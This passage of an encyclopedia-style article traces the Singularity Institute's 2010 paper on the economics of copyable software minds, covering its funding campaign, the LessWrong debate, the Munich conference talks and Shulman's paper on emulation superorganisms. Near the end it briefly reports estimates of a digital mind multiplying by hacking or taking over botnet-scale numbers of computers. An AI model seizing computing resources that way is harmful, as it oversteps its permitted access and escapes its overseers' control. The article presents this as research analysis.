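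To help those who would lose out, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and their copies to banning them, since a tax would leave more total wealth to share. He admitted that, counted per copy, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also opposed delaying uploads, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. The first few uploads could then run faster and copy themselves more cheaply, and might fill most jobs before anyone else could compete.

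## The paper's place in the Singularity Institute's early research

The growth model began as one item on a list of papers that the Singularity Institute invited donors to fund. In the winter of 2009–10, the institute ran a fundraising campaign called the Singularity Research Challenge, with up to $100,000 in matching funds. *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a blog post from that December, noted that donors could, unusually, choose which research proposals to fund. Anyone who gave at least $1,000 could also suggest a new topic to Anna Salamon.

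Each proposal had a budget. The institute expected a paper on anthropics, the study of what observers can infer from their own existence, to cost $5,960. This covered $1,400 for conference fees, flights and a motel, plus 1.9 months of a researcher's time at $2,400 a month. The institute allowed only 1.25 months for an ordinary conference paper, which would total $4,400 with the same travel costs.

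One of the proposals was "Software Minds and Endogenous Growth". Donors met the $100,000 target by the end of February 2010 but gave more than three-quarters of the money to the institute's general fund.

In a 2011 discussion under the post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, a reader asked what had become of the proposals. The person who answered was evidently Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, because he mentioned his joint work with Anders Sandberg and with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He said that the software minds proposal had led to the conference paper, which was still in development and not yet a journal article. Donors had earmarked money for only two papers in the campaign, and this was not one of them. If the institute paid for the work, the money probably came from general funds.

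No journal version is known. In 2012 Sotala still cited the paper as an institute report dated August 10, 2010, although he cited two companion papers as part of the conference proceedings.

The growth paper did better than most of the proposals, coming out less than six months after the campaign closed. Shulman admitted to a "substantial planning fallacy", meaning that the institute had underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to finish the papers. An outside author never delivered the paper on philanthropy and AI risk. A conference accepted another paper, on containing a superintelligence, but the organisers then cancelled the conference.

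Shulman's answer is also slight evidence about who the fourth author was. He listed San Diego State University, where the mathematician Peter Salamon taught, among the places that had hosted a talk on his work with Sandberg on brain emulation, so the institute had at least some contact with the university.

### Why the institute wanted academic papers

The LessWrong post made a case for paying for papers, which its author and others had worked out at a training camp the week before. They assumed that one AI researcher, chosen at random, would have the key insight that makes advanced AI possible, and that humanity would survive only if that researcher took safety seriously. They also assumed that a hundred good papers in the right journals would convince a certain share of researchers to do so. The benefit is then

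reduction in risk per dollar = A × R / (100 × C)

A is the chance of a catastrophe that such care would prevent, R is the share of researchers whom the papers would convince, and C is the cost of one paper. With A at 10%, R at 30% and C at $100,000, each dollar reduces the risk by three parts in a billion. For a population of seven billion, that is 21 lives saved per dollar, not the little over two given in the post.

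Commenters soon disputed the estimate. One cut the estimated benefit about 300-fold, which raised the cost to about $14 per life, partly because most researchers who agreed that safety mattered would still not know how to achieve it. Another asked why the chance of a preventable catastrophe should be 10% and not, say, 0.000001%. The lower figure alone would raise the original cost from 5 cents per life to almost $500,000, so the calculation supports paying for papers only if one already believes the risk is large.

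The institute did not endorse the model, and its own people disagreed about how much papers could achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and best-known writer, replied that academic persuasion only buys time, "and not very much of that". He argued that when one researcher gives up a dangerous design, another can still pursue it, and that humanity will be safe only when somebody solves the harder problem of building an AI with the right goals. He preferred to recruit a small team to work on that. Others answered that universities employ many more clever people than the institute ever could, and that persuading them to work on the problem would make a solution more likely. Shulman thought good papers helped, but warned that well-publicized bad work could damage a young field's reputation.

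Credibility was another reason to publish. One critic in the thread dismissed the institute as having "a few papers that lack a lot of mathematical rigor" and said that Yudkowsky could dispel such doubts by getting a technical paper through peer review. "Economic Implications of Software Minds" extends a standard economic model, so it was closer to what this critic wanted than most of the institute's writing. But it was presented at a philosophy conference, where few growth economists would have been in the audience to test the equations. The institute also planned for only modest effort. The LessWrong post allowed a full year of a graduate student's time for one really good paper, but the campaign's standard allowance was about five weeks.

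### The Munich conference

Steven Kaas presented the growth paper at the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, held in Munich from October 4 to 6, 2010. The conference also covered the everyday practice of computing, which was far from most of the institute's themes. One example was *Software development* (2010), a six-page paper subtitled "Out of the black box". The institute's researchers already knew the conference series. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists a paper of his on arms control and intelligence explosions at the 2009 meeting.

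Anna Salamon spoke on whether intelligence rests on simple principles, a question she had studied with Steve Rayhawk and János Kramár. In Sotala's description, the core of intelligence might fit into a compact theory like relativity, or it might be a collection of separate tricks, like a Swiss army knife. In the second case, improving a mind would be slow and difficult. The growth argument would still hold, because a factory can build more computers to run a mind that nobody fully understands.

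Sotala's own talk was on the advantages of digital minds, the subject of his 2012 article. Some of these advantages don't depend on copying. A mind that runs 10% faster than a person gains more than an extra month of thinking each year. Better algorithms can also matter more than better hardware. He cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

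Shulman and Sandberg's talk, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), was the most relevant to the growth model. It started from an argument, made by several AI researchers, that computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades and the software for human-level AI will follow within another two, so such AI will probably exist before 2060. However, the software could take much longer. After a long delay, far more computing power would be available than the software needs, which Sotala calls a hardware overhang.

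An overhang would make the acceleration start much more abruptly. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware is cheap enough, the same money pays for 1,024 times as many minds. In the reconstructed growth model, spending that would have added 1% to the research workforce without the delay, and raised the growth of ideas from 2% a year to 2.02%, instead adds ten times the existing workforce and raises growth to more than 22%.

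J. Bach, whose paper directly follows Shulman and Sandberg's in the Munich proceedings, thought the subject less important. According to Sotala's summary, Bach argued that companies, governments and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would make such organisations stronger without changing anything fundamental. Sotala replied that organisations can add members but cannot speed up their members' thinking, and that they become less efficient as they grow.

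Sandberg wrote after the conference that a field of study was becoming possible but was still at an early stage.

### Shulman on groups of copied minds

In the same year the institute published another paper on the economics of copying. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked how copies of the same person would treat one another. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims, and argued that competition would favour such groups.

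A superorganism's first advantage is that it can delete tired workers. People do their best work for only part of the day. A superorganism could save an emulation's state at its peak, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. An emulation that cared about its own survival would refuse this arrangement. Shulman thought the method might multiply output several times over for jobs that take less than an hour.

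The second advantage builds up over time. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could test changes to the emulation software the same way, though most of these changes would probably cause mental impairment or illness.

Both methods increase the skilled work that a given amount of hardware can do, which is the constant c in the reconstructed growth model. If software minds already do nearly all the research and capital keeps pace with ideas, doubling c halves the time left before the equations reach infinity. It also halves the ceiling on human wages, even if computers do not get any cheaper. Shulman, though, took his economics from Hanson rather than from his colleagues' model.

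It is uncertain whether enough people would accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. He points out that the copy in this case is one's own successor, whereas a deleted emulation would leave behind a sibling copy. But a few willing people might be enough. If ordinary emulations earn only what their computers cost to rent, a group that gets 10% more work from each computer can pay 10% more for it and outbid them. This assumes that wages have already fallen to subsistence. Emulations with savings or a protected skill could hold out for longer.

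The consequences could be military as well as economic. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to the retaliation. That would be a disaster for people who value their own lives, but a superorganism could replace the members it lost. If it could double its hardware every four weeks, it would be back to full strength in about 13 weeks.

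The same loyalty could also help two distrustful governments keep the peace. Each could supply copies to joint inspection teams and regularly restore them to an earlier saved state, so the copies couldn't drift from their original values or bring secrets home. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make a single world authority easier to form. This raises the risk of permanent tyranny but lowers the risk that unrestrained competition would strip future minds of everything people value. Shulman's paper, about who would control an economy of copies, was closer to the institute's main concern than the growth paper, which was about how quickly that economy would expand.

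### Later use of the paper

Few later works are known to have used the growth paper. Sotala cites it once, in the introduction to his 2012 article, alongside Hanson's work on machine intelligence, as a general study of the economic effects of digital minds that can be copied. He doesn't mention its model or result. For the economics of copying, he relies on Hanson's 1994 and 2008 articles. He cites Shulman's superorganism paper six times, for specific claims about testing, motivation and cooperation.

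The institute's interests were moving elsewhere. In January 2011 Anna Salamon listed copying among the reasons to expect rapid change from AI. She wrote that digital minds could multiply by buying more computers, or by other means such as hacking. Growth models that depend on saving and investment leave out such theft of computing power. Sotala later made a rough estimate that a mind able to take over as many computers as the largest known networks of hijacked machines might run 12,000 copies of itself, if each computer were a hundred times as powerful as one from 2012.

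By 2013 Yudkowsky was distinguishing more sharply between economic growth and the growth of intelligence. In *New report*, which announced his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he agreed with Sandberg that several authors had written formulas for sudden accelerations in economic or technological growth. But he was interested in the intelligence explosion, an older thesis of the mathematician I. J. Good. In the growth model as reconstructed here, the minds become more numerous and have more ideas to work with, but no single mind becomes more intelligent.

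The argument is much better known than the paper. *Economic consequences of AGI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes the same feedback between better machines and faster research. The overlap is weak evidence of the paper's influence, since Solomonoff had described a similar loop in 1985.

Economists studying such feedback usually start from the research of Aghion, Jones and Jones, who treated AI as the latest stage in the automation of tasks, not as a way to manufacture people's skills. The literature has since grown, and Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey it in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in September 2025. They also kept an earlier version available that explains the basic concepts for readers from outside economics.
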